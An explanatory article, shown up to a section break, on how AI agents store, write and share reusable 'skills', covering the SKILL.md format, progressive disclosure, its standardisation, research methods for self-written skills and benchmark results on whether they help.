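# How AI agents write, download and share skills

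## What is an agent skill, and where is it stored?

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, for one class of tasks. It is usually a folder of files that an AI agent opens when it needs them for a task. People write skills for agents, and agents also write their own. Anyone can copy the folder from one agent to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the format in October 2025. A year later, more than 70 agent products supported it, including some from Anthropic's competitors, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

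Skills let an agent keep what it has worked out. Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers inside it that are set by training. Without further training, the agent can keep what it has worked out only by writing it down outside the model.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text and cannot open a file or run a program. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each about four characters long in English. An agent is a language model working in a loop inside a harness. The harness is software that gives the model tools, files and instructions, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses.

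*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the loop. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the same cycle as *oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁*, which stands for an observation, reasoning, an action and the resulting observation.

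An agent does most of its work with two kinds of tool, a command line and a file system. It can use the command line to write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and the file system to save files that remain after the loop ends.

Suppose a company asks an agent for its monthly electricity report. The agent lists the meter files, writes a short script to add them up, and gets a total that is far too low. After twenty more tool calls, it finds that the total is wrong because the Leeds site reports in megawatt-hours and every other site reports in kilowatt-hours. It corrects the script and delivers the report.

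### Why the agent forgets, and where learning can persist

At that point the discovery about Leeds exists only in the text of one conversation, and perhaps in a leftover script that nobody will look for. Bolin explains that Codex's requests to the model are stateless, so the harness sends the whole history again at every step. When the user opens a new conversation, the harness builds a fresh prompt without the old history. The new instance (a new running copy of the same model) will either get the Leeds figures wrong or make another twenty tool calls to work them out. *SoK*, a review of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

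An agent can start forgetting before a conversation ends. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and its own output. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows past a threshold, Codex "compacts" it, replacing it with a much shorter version. The agent can lose any detail that the shorter version omits.

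The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into three kinds, and these are also the three places where learning can persist:

| Place | How something gets there | How long it lasts | Which instances it affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The agent reads or writes it during the conversation | Until the conversation ends or the harness compacts it | Only this one |
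| Files and other external storage | The agent or a person saves it | Until someone deletes it | Any instance that can read the store and does so |
| Weights | Someone trains the model further | As long as that version of the model is in use | Every instance of that version |

Training is the most thorough option, since the result takes up no room in the context window. It is also expensive to repeat for each specialised field, and it can cost the model some of its generality. Files are cheap, and a person can read and correct them, but a file has no effect until something brings it to the model's attention. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this in a formula for what an agent with an external store produces at step *t*:

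```
y_t ~ f_θ( φ(o_t, s_t) ⊕ ψ(M_t; q_t) )
```

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *φ(oₜ, sₜ)* for what the agent currently observes and its other state, and *Mₜ* for the external store. The function *ψ* retrieves whatever in the store matches the query *qₜ*, and *⊕* joins the two, for example by pasting the retrieved text into the prompt. Saving a note changes *M* but not *θ*. If *ψ* fails to fetch the note about Leeds at the right moment, the agent behaves as if the note had never been written. Any scheme for storing what agents learn therefore has to solve retrieval as well as storage, and the skill format largely addresses retrieval.

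### Skills, tools, memories and prompts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help, defines a skill as a reusable package of procedural knowledge, kept in files, for a class of tasks. A procedure for producing a report in any month is a skill, but the finished October report and a file of October's answers are not, because they apply only to October.

A tool is a single operation with fixed inputs and outputs, such as a web search or a function that reads a spreadsheet. According to Zhou, Wang and colleagues, a tool makes an action possible, while a skill specifies when and in what order to take actions, what to do if one fails and how to check the result. In the electricity case, the total was wrong even though every tool worked correctly.

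A stored memory records a fact or an event, such as that Leeds reports in megawatt-hours, while a skill records how to do something. Jiang and colleagues compare this with psychology's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), memory helps with continuity and skills help with variance. Continuity is a problem because the context window is finite and little survives a session, and variance is a problem because a model that works out a long procedure afresh each time will not work it out the same way. In practice memories and skills overlap, since both are usually text in a file, and the fact about Leeds could go in either. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code suggests keeping standing facts about a project in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session, and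 turning a section of that file into a skill once it has grown into a procedure.

A prompt is what a user types for the task at hand. It lasts only for that conversation, so the user has to supply it again next time.

Jiang and colleagues also define a skill formally as *S = (C, π, T, R)*. *C* is an applicability condition, which determines from the situation and the goal whether the skill fits. *π* is the policy, the procedure itself, written in words, code or both. *T* is a termination condition, which determines when the job is done. *R* is an interface with a name, parameters and return values, so that an agent or another skill can call it. This definition is stricter than common practice. The format that most agents now use has a field for the name and one for a description that serves as *C*, but none for *T*, so a skill has a stopping rule only if its author writes one into the text.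 Li and colleagues examined 767,430 public skills and found that 59.9% consisted of a single text file. Such a skill differs from a saved prompt mainly in its description and how the harness uses it.

### Inside a skill folder

The one required part of a skill is a file named SKILL.md. Suppose that the agent in the electricity case, or the person who employs it, writes up the procedure:

```
meter-report/
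├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── check_readings.py
├── references/
│   └── clock-changes.md
└── assets/
    └── report-template.docx
```

The SKILL.md file might read as follows:

```
---
name: meter-report
description: Builds the monthly electricity report from the sites'
  meter files. Use when the user asks for the energy report or
  mentions meter readings.
---

# Monthly electricity report

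1. For March or October, read references/clock-changes.md first.
2. Run scripts/check_readings.py on the month's files. Resolve
   every line it lists before going on.
3. Leeds reports in megawatt-hours. Multiply its readings by 1,000.
4. Fill in assets/report-template.docx.
5. The job is done when the site totals add up to the grand total.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata, and the rest is free text. The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the format, requires two metadata fields, a name and a description. The name must match the folder's name and may have up to 64 characters, all lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. The description may have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields hold a licence, the software the skill needs, extra labels, and a list of tools the agent may use without asking (an experimental field).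 The free text can have any structure, but the specification recommends keeping it under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens and moving longer material into separate files.

By convention, those files go into three subfolders: `scripts/` for programs the agent can run, `references/` for documents it may need to read, and `assets/` for templates and data. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the article that launched the format, gives two reasons for including programs. A program can do some tasks, such as sorting a list, with far less computation than a language model needs to generate the result token by token, and it does the same thing every time. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, for example, includes a Python script that extracts the fields of a form.

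Most skills are smaller than the invented example. In the sample that Li and colleagues collected, the median SKILL.md file was 4.8 kilobytes, or about 1,200 tokens. The median for the whole folder was about 1,800 tokens. About 86% of the skills had five files or fewer. The largest skill was over 1.6 gigabytes.

The folder's location determines which agents can use the skill. In Claude Code, a skill in the user's home directory is available in all of that user's projects, while a skill inside a project's folder is available only in that project. An organisation can also supply skills to all its users. If two of these skills have the same name, the organisation's version takes precedence over the user's, and the user's over the project's, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's other products have different rules, described in *Agent Skills*, a page of its developer documentation.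 A skill uploaded through the programming interface is available to everyone in the developer's workspace, while a skill uploaded to the Claude website is available only to the user who uploaded it. Skills do not synchronise between products, so a skill available to one Claude instance may be missing from another that the same person uses.

### Progressive disclosure

An agent with many skills cannot keep them all in its context window. The format therefore uses progressive disclosure, in which the harness shows the model a short description of every skill and the model opens the full text of only the skills it needs. With the electricity skill installed, the steps are as follows.

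1. At the start of a session the harness copies the name and description of each installed skill into the prompt. The model has not seen any of the instructions yet.
2. The user asks for the October energy report. The model matches the request to the description of `meter-report` and calls a tool to read SKILL.md. The instructions, including the line about Leeds, now enter the context window.
3. Because the month is October, the model also reads `clock-changes.md`. In June it would leave that file closed, at no cost.
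4. The model has the harness run `check_readings.py`. Only the program's output enters the context window; the code does not.
5. The model carries out the remaining steps with its usual tools.

The model decides whether to open a skill based only on its description. The Agent Skills specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it omits the specific operations and when to use them. A skill with excellent instructions may go unused if its description is vague.

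The saving is easy to work out. Anthropic's documentation puts the name and description at about 100 tokens per skill. Take a library of 200 skills, each with a SKILL.md file of the median length:

| What is in the context window | Calculation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 SKILL.md files in full | 200 × 1,200 | 240,000 |
| Names and descriptions only | 200 × 100 | 20,000 |
| Names and descriptions, one skill open | 20,000 + 1,200 | 21,200 |
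| Names and descriptions, three skills open | 20,000 + 3,600 | 23,600 |

With one skill open, progressive disclosure uses about one eleventh of the space needed to load all 200 skills at the start. The agent would have to open 184 of them in a single session before progressive disclosure used more space. The full library would not fit in a context window of 200,000 tokens, while the descriptions would take up a tenth of the window.

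These figures are rough. Multiplying the median by 200 probably understates the size of the full library, because a minority of very long files raises the average. A quarter of the SKILL.md files that Li and colleagues measured were longer than 9.2 kilobytes, or about 2,300 tokens. Descriptions also vary in length. One that used all 1,024 permitted characters would be about 256 tokens, and 200 of that length would total about 51,000. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can install many skills "without context penalty". This is roughly true for ten skills but not for 200, because the 20,000 tokens of descriptions are present at every step of the loop, even if the agent never opens a skill. Caching, in which the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, reduces the computation needed to process the descriptions but does not free the space they occupy.

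Once an agent opens a skill in Claude Code, the text of SKILL.md stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. When the harness compacts a long conversation, it reattaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill the agent has used, starting with the most recent, up to a total of 25,000 tokens. If the agent has used many skills, the ones it opened earliest can drop out entirely.

### How the format became a standard

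The idea of a skill is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to theories of human procedural memory and to reinforcement learning research on "options", reusable sub-procedures with conditions for starting and stopping. The SKILL.md format originated in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the program handled general office work well but often lacked the procedures that a particular business follows.

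Simon Willison's *16 posts tagged “skills”* (2026) is a software developer's running record of how skills spread. On October 10, 2025, Willison published a set of skill folders that he had got Claude to copy out of its own working environment, where Anthropic was already using them to produce Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Anthropic announced the feature on October 16. By mid-December, OpenAI had added support for skills to Codex CLI and ChatGPT without announcing it. OpenAI could do this quickly because any agent that can read files can use a skill.

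Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. The first adopters included the code editors Cursor and VS Code and the code-hosting site GitHub, and OpenAI added skills to its Codex documentation within two days. In February 2026, OpenAI opened the feature to developers who build on its models. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then developers had published a million skills. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard.

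The standard still leaves much undefined. Willison called the December version "heavily under-specified", pointing to the free-form field for extra labels and to the list of pre-approved tools, which each harness may treat differently. Versioned releases, a formal procedure for changes and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still on the proposed roadmap in October 2026. A shared format also does not give every agent the same abilities. *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement (Jones, 2026), notes that an agent that loads a skill still needs the access and capabilities to carry it out.

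## How does an agent write a new skill for itself?

An agent writes a skill by turning work it has just finished into instructions and code for the next task of the same kind. It usually attempts a task, extracts what worked, writes it down as code or text, tests it, stores it, retrieves it for a similar task, and revises it when it fails. Systems differ most in how they test a skill, but each needs some signal that the skill is good before other instances rely on it. A mistake in a skill can recur every time an agent opens it, instead of ending with one conversation as mistakes usually do.

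### The cycle on one example

In the earlier electricity report example, the agent delivered the October figures after discovering that Leeds reports in megawatt-hours. Its trajectory, the record of its steps and their results, contains about forty tool calls, many of them dead ends.

To extract what worked, the agent separates what will still hold next month, such as the fact about Leeds, from what held only in October. A more general lesson is that comparing a site's total with the previous month's would reveal a wrong unit at any site, because the error changes the total by a factor of about 1,000.

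The agent writes the fact as a line in SKILL.md and the general lesson as a script, `check_readings.py`, with this function at its core:

```python
def check_readings(this_month, last_month, factor=50):
    problems = []
    for site, total in this_month.items():
        ratio = total / last_month[site]
        if ratio > factor or ratio < 1 / factor:
            problems.append(f"{site}: {total}, last month {last_month[site]}")
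    return problems
```

The agent tests the function by running it on the original October files and the finished September report. The function lists only Leeds, at 95.2 against 97,100 the month before. The agent then multiplies the Hull reading by 1,000 in a copy of the files and confirms that the function lists Hull too. It stores the script and SKILL.md in the `meter-report` folder. In November a new instance finds the skill by its description and runs the script.

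In January the company opens a site in York. York has no December figure, so `last_month[site]` causes an error and the script stops. The agent revises the skill by adding three lines at the top of the loop:

```python
        if site not in last_month:
            problems.append(f"{site}: no figure for last month")
            continue
```

The script had passed both of its tests, but neither test included a new site.

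### Voyager's library of Minecraft programs

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early agent that ran this whole cycle in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. They connected GPT-4 to the game through a programming interface, without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 proposed increasingly difficult tasks and wrote a program for each. A program that worked became a skill, with a name such as `craftStoneShovel`, and later programs could build on it.

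After each attempt, GPT-4 received the game's messages (for instance, that an iron chestplate needed seven more ingots) and any errors from the code. A separate instance of GPT-4 acted as a critic, judging from the state of the game whether the program had completed the task and suggesting a fix if it had not. If the critic still judged the task incomplete after four rounds of rewriting, the agent moved on to another task.

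GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each accepted program. Voyager stored the program under the description's embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafted a rough suggestion for solving it, and Voyager used that draft and the latest feedback from the game to fetch the five skills whose descriptions were closest in meaning.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%. The skill library made little difference on easy tasks but helped more on hard ones. Voyager reached stone tools in 11 rounds with the library and 9 without it, and iron tools in 21 rounds with it and 29 without. Voyager was also tested on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, starting with an empty inventory. It completed every attempt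 with the library, in 18 to 21 rounds on average, but took 26 to 36 rounds without it and failed once. These comparisons rest on three runs each, so they are only suggestive.

The critic also made mistakes. It sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which a defeated spider leaves behind, as a sign that the agent had won.

### A costly model makes the tool, a cheap one uses it

In the same month, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the cycle between two models. The more expensive model, GPT-4, received three solved examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and wrote a Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, GPT-4 read the error and tried again. It then turned three more examples into tests. The finished tool was the function plus those tests, which showed the cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, how to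 turn a question in words into a function call.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 18.9% of the scheduling questions correctly by itself and all of them with the tool. It was much worse at making tools, failing in all five attempts on three of the six tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of its five attempts on the same tasks.

Cai and colleagues found the tests useful more as worked examples for the cheap model than as checks. When a test failed, GPT-4 could correct the function call in the test but not the function itself, and error messages led it to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials.

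### Learning from successes

Voyager saved a program for each completed task, so its library could fill with near-copies. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares many successful trajectories and keeps the procedures they share.

The method is for tasks that can be described as finite-state machines. Such a task has a finite set of states and actions, and a rule *δ(s, a) = s′* that gives the next state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A successful trajectory is a path from a starting state to a goal state. The agent has only a collection of paths that reached the goal, not a map of all the states.

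In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, one path might lead through two drawers, a desk and a bed before the agent takes a book. Another might lead past two shelves and two drawers to a mug. The paths differ in length and in the places they visit, but both follow one pattern once variables replace the names:

```
repeat
    go to the next place
    if the place is closed, open it
until the object is in view
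take the object
```

SKILL-DISCO finds such patterns and compiles them into code in five stages:

1. A language model rewrites each successful trajectory as a program with loops, branches and variables.
2. The model cuts each program into pieces that achieve one subgoal, such as finding an object, and discards any piece that is a single action.
3. It groups pieces from different trajectories that follow the same pattern. Groups that cover many trajectories become candidate skills.
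4. For each candidate it writes a specification: a name, the inputs, what must be true before and after the skill runs, and any side effects.
5. It writes Python code to meet the specification and runs the code on tasks that it has kept aside.

The first signal that a skill is good is therefore its coverage, which stage 3 estimates as

```
r_k ≈ (1/N) × Σ_i 1[pattern k matches trajectory i]
```

where *N* is the number of trajectories and the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A search pattern that appears in 150 of 200 trajectories scores 0.75. The second signal comes from running the code in stage 5. The code has to run without errors, achieve the result in its specification and save actions. If it fails, the model rewrites it with the error as feedback, and after a fixed number of retries the system discards it.

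GPT-4o produced five skills from 200 ALFWorld tasks. Each call to a skill replaced 5.6 separate actions on average, and at most 33. When Guo and colleagues skipped the comparison across trajectories and wrote skills from single trajectories, they got 43 overlapping skills, and the agent often called the wrong variant. The agent completed 99.3% of the test tasks with the five skills, 96.3% with no skills, and 53.0% with the 43 skills.

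The method needs successful attempts to start from, so it has few to use on tasks where even the best models rarely succeed. It also doesn't help with tasks that have no repeated procedure, such as writing an essay.

### Learning from failures

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) develops skills by analyzing wrong answers, so it needs questions with known correct answers. It uses three agents and leaves the underlying model unchanged. An executor answers a batch of training questions. A proposer reads the trajectories that led to wrong answers, along with the correct answers, diagnoses what went wrong, and proposes a new skill or an edit to an existing one. A builder turns the proposal into a skill folder.

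The executor then answers a separate set of validation questions with the new folder installed. EvoSkill keeps the three best versions of the agent so far and improves them in turn. A new version joins them if there is a free place or if its validation score beats the weakest version's. The proposer can also consult a log of all earlier proposals and their scores, including rejected ones, to avoid repeating ideas that failed.

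One of the test sets was OfficeQA, 246 questions about figures in US Treasury bulletins. To find failures among the training answers, EvoSkill checks each numerical answer at five tolerances *τ* for relative error (0, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%). Each tolerance has the weight *w(τ) = 1/(1 + 20τ)*, and a weighted average below 0.8 counts as a failure. The weights are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33, which total 3.33. Only an exact answer passes, because even an answer that is off by half a percent misses the zero tolerance and scores 2.33/3.33 = 0.70.

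The resulting skills address specific errors. For example, after the executor mistakenly read figures from neighbouring cells of a table, the builder wrote a procedure for verifying every figure taken from a table. Another skill, for questions that need web searches, requires the agent to find at least three independent sources before answering.

The validation score determines which skills are kept, and on OfficeQA it was based on 17 questions. A single answer changes the score by almost 6 percentage points, so a version can be kept by luck. Alzubi and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Their best result, a rise from 60.6% to about 68% on OfficeQA, came from combining the skills of separate runs. A score based on answers can also miss defects in the skill files. In one skill that they print in full, SKILL.md contains an instruction to run `analyze_timeseries.py`, but the script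 is labelled `analysis.py`.

### Writing tests without an answer key

Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no collection of successful attempts and no list of correct answers. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an agent that has only the task description, its working files and access to the web.

OpenSkill searches the web for what the agent needs to do the task, such as documentation, code examples and common pitfalls. It also looks for facts for checking the result, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the published output for a known input. A filter removes the benchmark's name from the queries to keep the search from turning up the answers.

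One session of the model, the creator, writes one to four skills and tries them on the task. A separate session, the verifier, writes up to 60 tests based on the checking facts. The verifier can open the creator's output files but not its reasoning or code, which makes it less likely to repeat the creator's mistakes. For the electricity report, the verifier could test that every site uses at least as much power in a month as a single household. Leeds, at 95.2, would fail this test, even though the verifier doesn't have the correct total.

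The signal is the share of these tests that the output passes. If any test fails, another model classifies the failure as a bug or a gap in knowledge. If it is a gap, OpenSkill searches again. The creator then uses the list of failures to repair the skill. The loop ends when every test passes or after three repairs.

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with the hidden tests of SkillsBench on 84 tasks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

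| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the verifier's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed the verifier's tests | 8 | 18 |

The verifier's tests and the hidden tests agreed on 51 tasks, or 60.7%. Predicting failure every time would have been right on 43 tasks, or 51.2%, so the verifier's tests were only slightly informative. Skills that passed them had a 57% chance of passing the hidden tests, compared with 31% for skills that failed them. A single failed check in the hidden tests meant failure on the task, and 12 of the 25 wrongly approved skills had passed most of the checks. Another 11 had produced output with the right form but partly wrong content, such as a well-formed file with incorrect numbers.

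More repair rounds did not make up for the weak signal. On SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning puzzles, accuracy fell from 82.7% with up to three rounds to 78.0% with up to ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to skills that fit the verifier's tests too closely.

### How often must an agent reuse a skill?

Writing a skill takes time and money, and the skill breaks even once later uses have saved as much. If writing takes *W* and each use saves *s*, that happens after *W/s* uses, rounded up. Suppose the agent used 30 tool calls to write and test `meter-report`. Each month the skill saves the 20 calls the agent needed to work out the problem with Leeds, but opening it and running its script takes two. The net saving is 18 calls a month, and 30/18 is about 1.7, so the skill breaks even in the second month.

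A skill saves the most money when it lets a cheap model replace an expensive one. Cai and colleagues say a GPT-4 call costs more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs 1 and a GPT-4 call costs 15, answering *n* questions with GPT-4 costs 15*n*. Making a tool with *k* calls to GPT-4 and then answering the questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo costs 15*k* + *n*. The two costs are equal at *n* = 15*k*/14. A tool that takes two calls to make, one for the function and one for the tests, pays for itself by the third question. If each step needs three retries, *k* is 8 and the tool pays for itself by the ninth question. The actual break-even points are somewhat higher because the prompts for making tools are longer.

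When the same model does the task with and without the skill, the saving can be tiny. Guo and colleagues measured the cost per ALFWorld task with and without their five skills. The table assumes, for illustration, that the library cost $10 to make:

| Model | Cost without skills | Cost with skills | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-chat | $0.01040 | $0.00739 | $0.00301 | 3,323 |
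| GPT-4o | $0.01090 | $0.01067 | $0.00023 | 43,479 |

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, skills raised GPT-4o's cost per task from 11.5 to 12.2 cents, so reusing them could not recover the cost of building the library by making attempts cheaper. But the agent solved 29.1% of the tasks instead of 23.9%, which lowered the cost per solved task from 48 cents to 42. Whether the library is worth building therefore depends on the value of a solved task.

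OpenSkill took about 749,000 tokens and 39 minutes to write the skills for one task. Yan and colleagues compare the median run with skills (368 seconds) to the average run without them (465 seconds). On those figures, the time saved would make up for the 39 minutes by the 25th run. But a few very long runs raised the average with skills to 845 seconds, so the skills saved no time on average.

### Hermes Agent, a deployed system

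If a skill is never used, the effort of writing it is wasted, and its description still takes up space in every prompt. An agent that saves skills automatically also needs a way to retire them. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves skills automatically and has a way to retire them.

The agent has standing instructions to save any non-trivial workflow as a skill. Nous Research's *Skills System*, part of the product's documentation, lists three typical occasions: the agent has worked out a multi-step procedure worth repeating, it has found a way past errors or dead ends, or the user has corrected its approach. A background review that runs about every ten turns can also write and change skills. A user can ask for a skill by typing `/learn` followed by a folder, a web address or a description of the procedure.

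CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a small trial of Hermes with an open-weight model, qwen3-coder:30b, on a laptop. The task was to repair a script that trained a statistical model on untidy data. Hermes got the script running in 14 tool calls and then saved a skill named `data-cleaning-for-machine-learning`, although the prompt had not mentioned skills. The script reported an accuracy of 1.0, but the original version measured accuracy on the same rows it had trained on, so the score is very little evidence that the workflow was sound. Hermes has no correct answers to check a user's own work against, so the decision to save a skill depends largely on the agent's judgement that the task went well.

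Under the documentation's rule of "lessons, not logs", a skill should contain the procedure, the commands that work, and each pitfall as a general rule with a brief reason, but no dates and no account of how the agent learned them. An automatic check warns when a skill breaks these conventions, for example when its SKILL.md file is longer than about 24,000 characters, but it never blocks a save. By default, Hermes saves without asking the user, but the `write_approval` setting holds every change until the user has reviewed it.

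To edit a skill, the agent can replace the whole file or send a patch, which contains only the old text and the new. Hermes prefers patches because they use fewer tokens. If Hull also switched to megawatt-hours, the patch to `meter-report` would contain this:

```
old_string: Leeds reports in megawatt-hours. Multiply its readings by 1,000.
new_string: Leeds and Hull report in megawatt-hours. Multiply their readings by 1,000.
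```

The background review can edit any skill it learns from, including those the user wrote or installed. A ledger records each change, and the user can reverse changes individually.

A program called the Curator retires skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, it runs when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and moves it to an archive after 30. These periods were 30 and 90 days in CodeCut's trial, and one line of the current documentation still gives the old figures. The Curator never deletes a skill on its own, and one command restores a skill from the archive. It can also have a model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because a full pass typically takes 50 to 100 model calls and changes the library extensively. In CodeCut's preview of such a merge, the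 Curator proposed folding three narrow data-cleaning skills into the general one.

By default the Curator manages only the skills that the background review created. If the agent saves a skill during a conversation, Hermes treats it as the user's, and the Curator leaves it alone unless the user hands it over. Many self-written skills can therefore accumulate without the Curator managing them. In a sample status report in the documentation, the Curator manages 43 skills and has no authority over another 112.

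The default periods also fit daily work better than monthly work. An agent that prepares the electricity report on the first of each month usually leaves `meter-report` unused for 30 or 31 days. If the background review created the skill, the Curator could archive it just before the next report is due. The user can prevent this by pinning the skill or naming it in a scheduled job.

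## Do skills that agents write for themselves help?

Skills that agents write for themselves have given mixed results, while skills that people write and check usually help. Self-written skills lowered the pass rate in the largest controlled comparison but raised it in several smaller studies, mostly where the agent got feedback on its attempts and could revise the skill. Even a skill that helps with the task it came from can be useless for the next one.

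### What curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, natural science, office work and software engineering. Li and colleagues chose them from 400 submissions. Each task has instructions, data files, at least one curated skill and a set of automatic tests, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. The instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to decide whether to open them. The skills may not contain file names or values from the task, since these could give away the answer.

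Each agent attempts every task three times with the skills installed and three times without. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness, which makes 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 attempts. The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points, and every combination improved. These are some of the results (OpenHands is an open-source harness):

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With curated skills | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
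| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | OpenHands | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
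| All 18 combinations (mean) | | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

Normalized gain is the improvement as a share of the room there was for improvement. If *p₀* is the pass rate without skills and *p₁* the pass rate with them, it is

```
g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)
```

For Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the normalized gain is (0.612 − 0.430) / (1 − 0.430) = 0.182 / 0.570, or 31.9%. Grok 4.3 gained slightly more points, but it had failed 77.2% of its attempts without skills, so its normalized gain is 24.4%. Comparing normalized gains can be misleading when the starting points are far apart. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both have a normalized gain of 50%, so it helps to report the gain in points as well.

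How much skills help also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Li and colleagues observed that agents in some harnesses reliably find and use their skills, while agents in others acknowledge a skill but don't use it.

The largest gains came on tasks that depend on a specialised procedure. In one task, the agent must use US streamflow data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1 of 54 attempts (1.9%). The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard method, fitting a Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, agents passed 37 of 54 attempts (68.5%).

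On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 attempts in 54, so chance may account for some of these cases. When Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without the skill, they found three recurring problems. Some skills prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked. Others gave a generic recipe in place of a good approach that the agent would have taken on its own. In the remaining cases, the skill required a framework that the agent couldn't debug.

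These results probably overstate how much a typical public skill helps, because the benchmark's skills average 10.1 on Li and colleagues' 12-point quality scale, while public skills average 6.2. Li and colleagues also didn't run a control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may come from having more text in the context window.

### How many skills, and how long?

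Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the number of skills that came with them and by the total length of the SKILL.md files:

| Tasks with | Number of tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 skill | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| 2 or 3 skills | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| 4 or more skills | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| Compact text (shortest quarter) | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
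| Standard text (next quarter) | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Detailed text | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive text (longest 5%) | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

Agents gained least when they had the most to read. Li and colleagues suggest that extra material distracts the agent or contains conflicting advice, and they recommend that skill writers record what an agent couldn't work out for itself rather than try to cover everything. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each row covers different tasks, and those that come with five skills may be harder to help with. The figure for comprehensive skills also rests on only five tasks. Giving agents a short and a long skill for the same task would be a better test.

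### What happened when agents wrote the skills

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills by running two sessions for each task. In the first, an agent called the creator received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills. Its instructions were to write skills for this type of task but not to solve the task directly. In the second, a new agent called the solver attempted the task with those skills installed instead of the curated ones.

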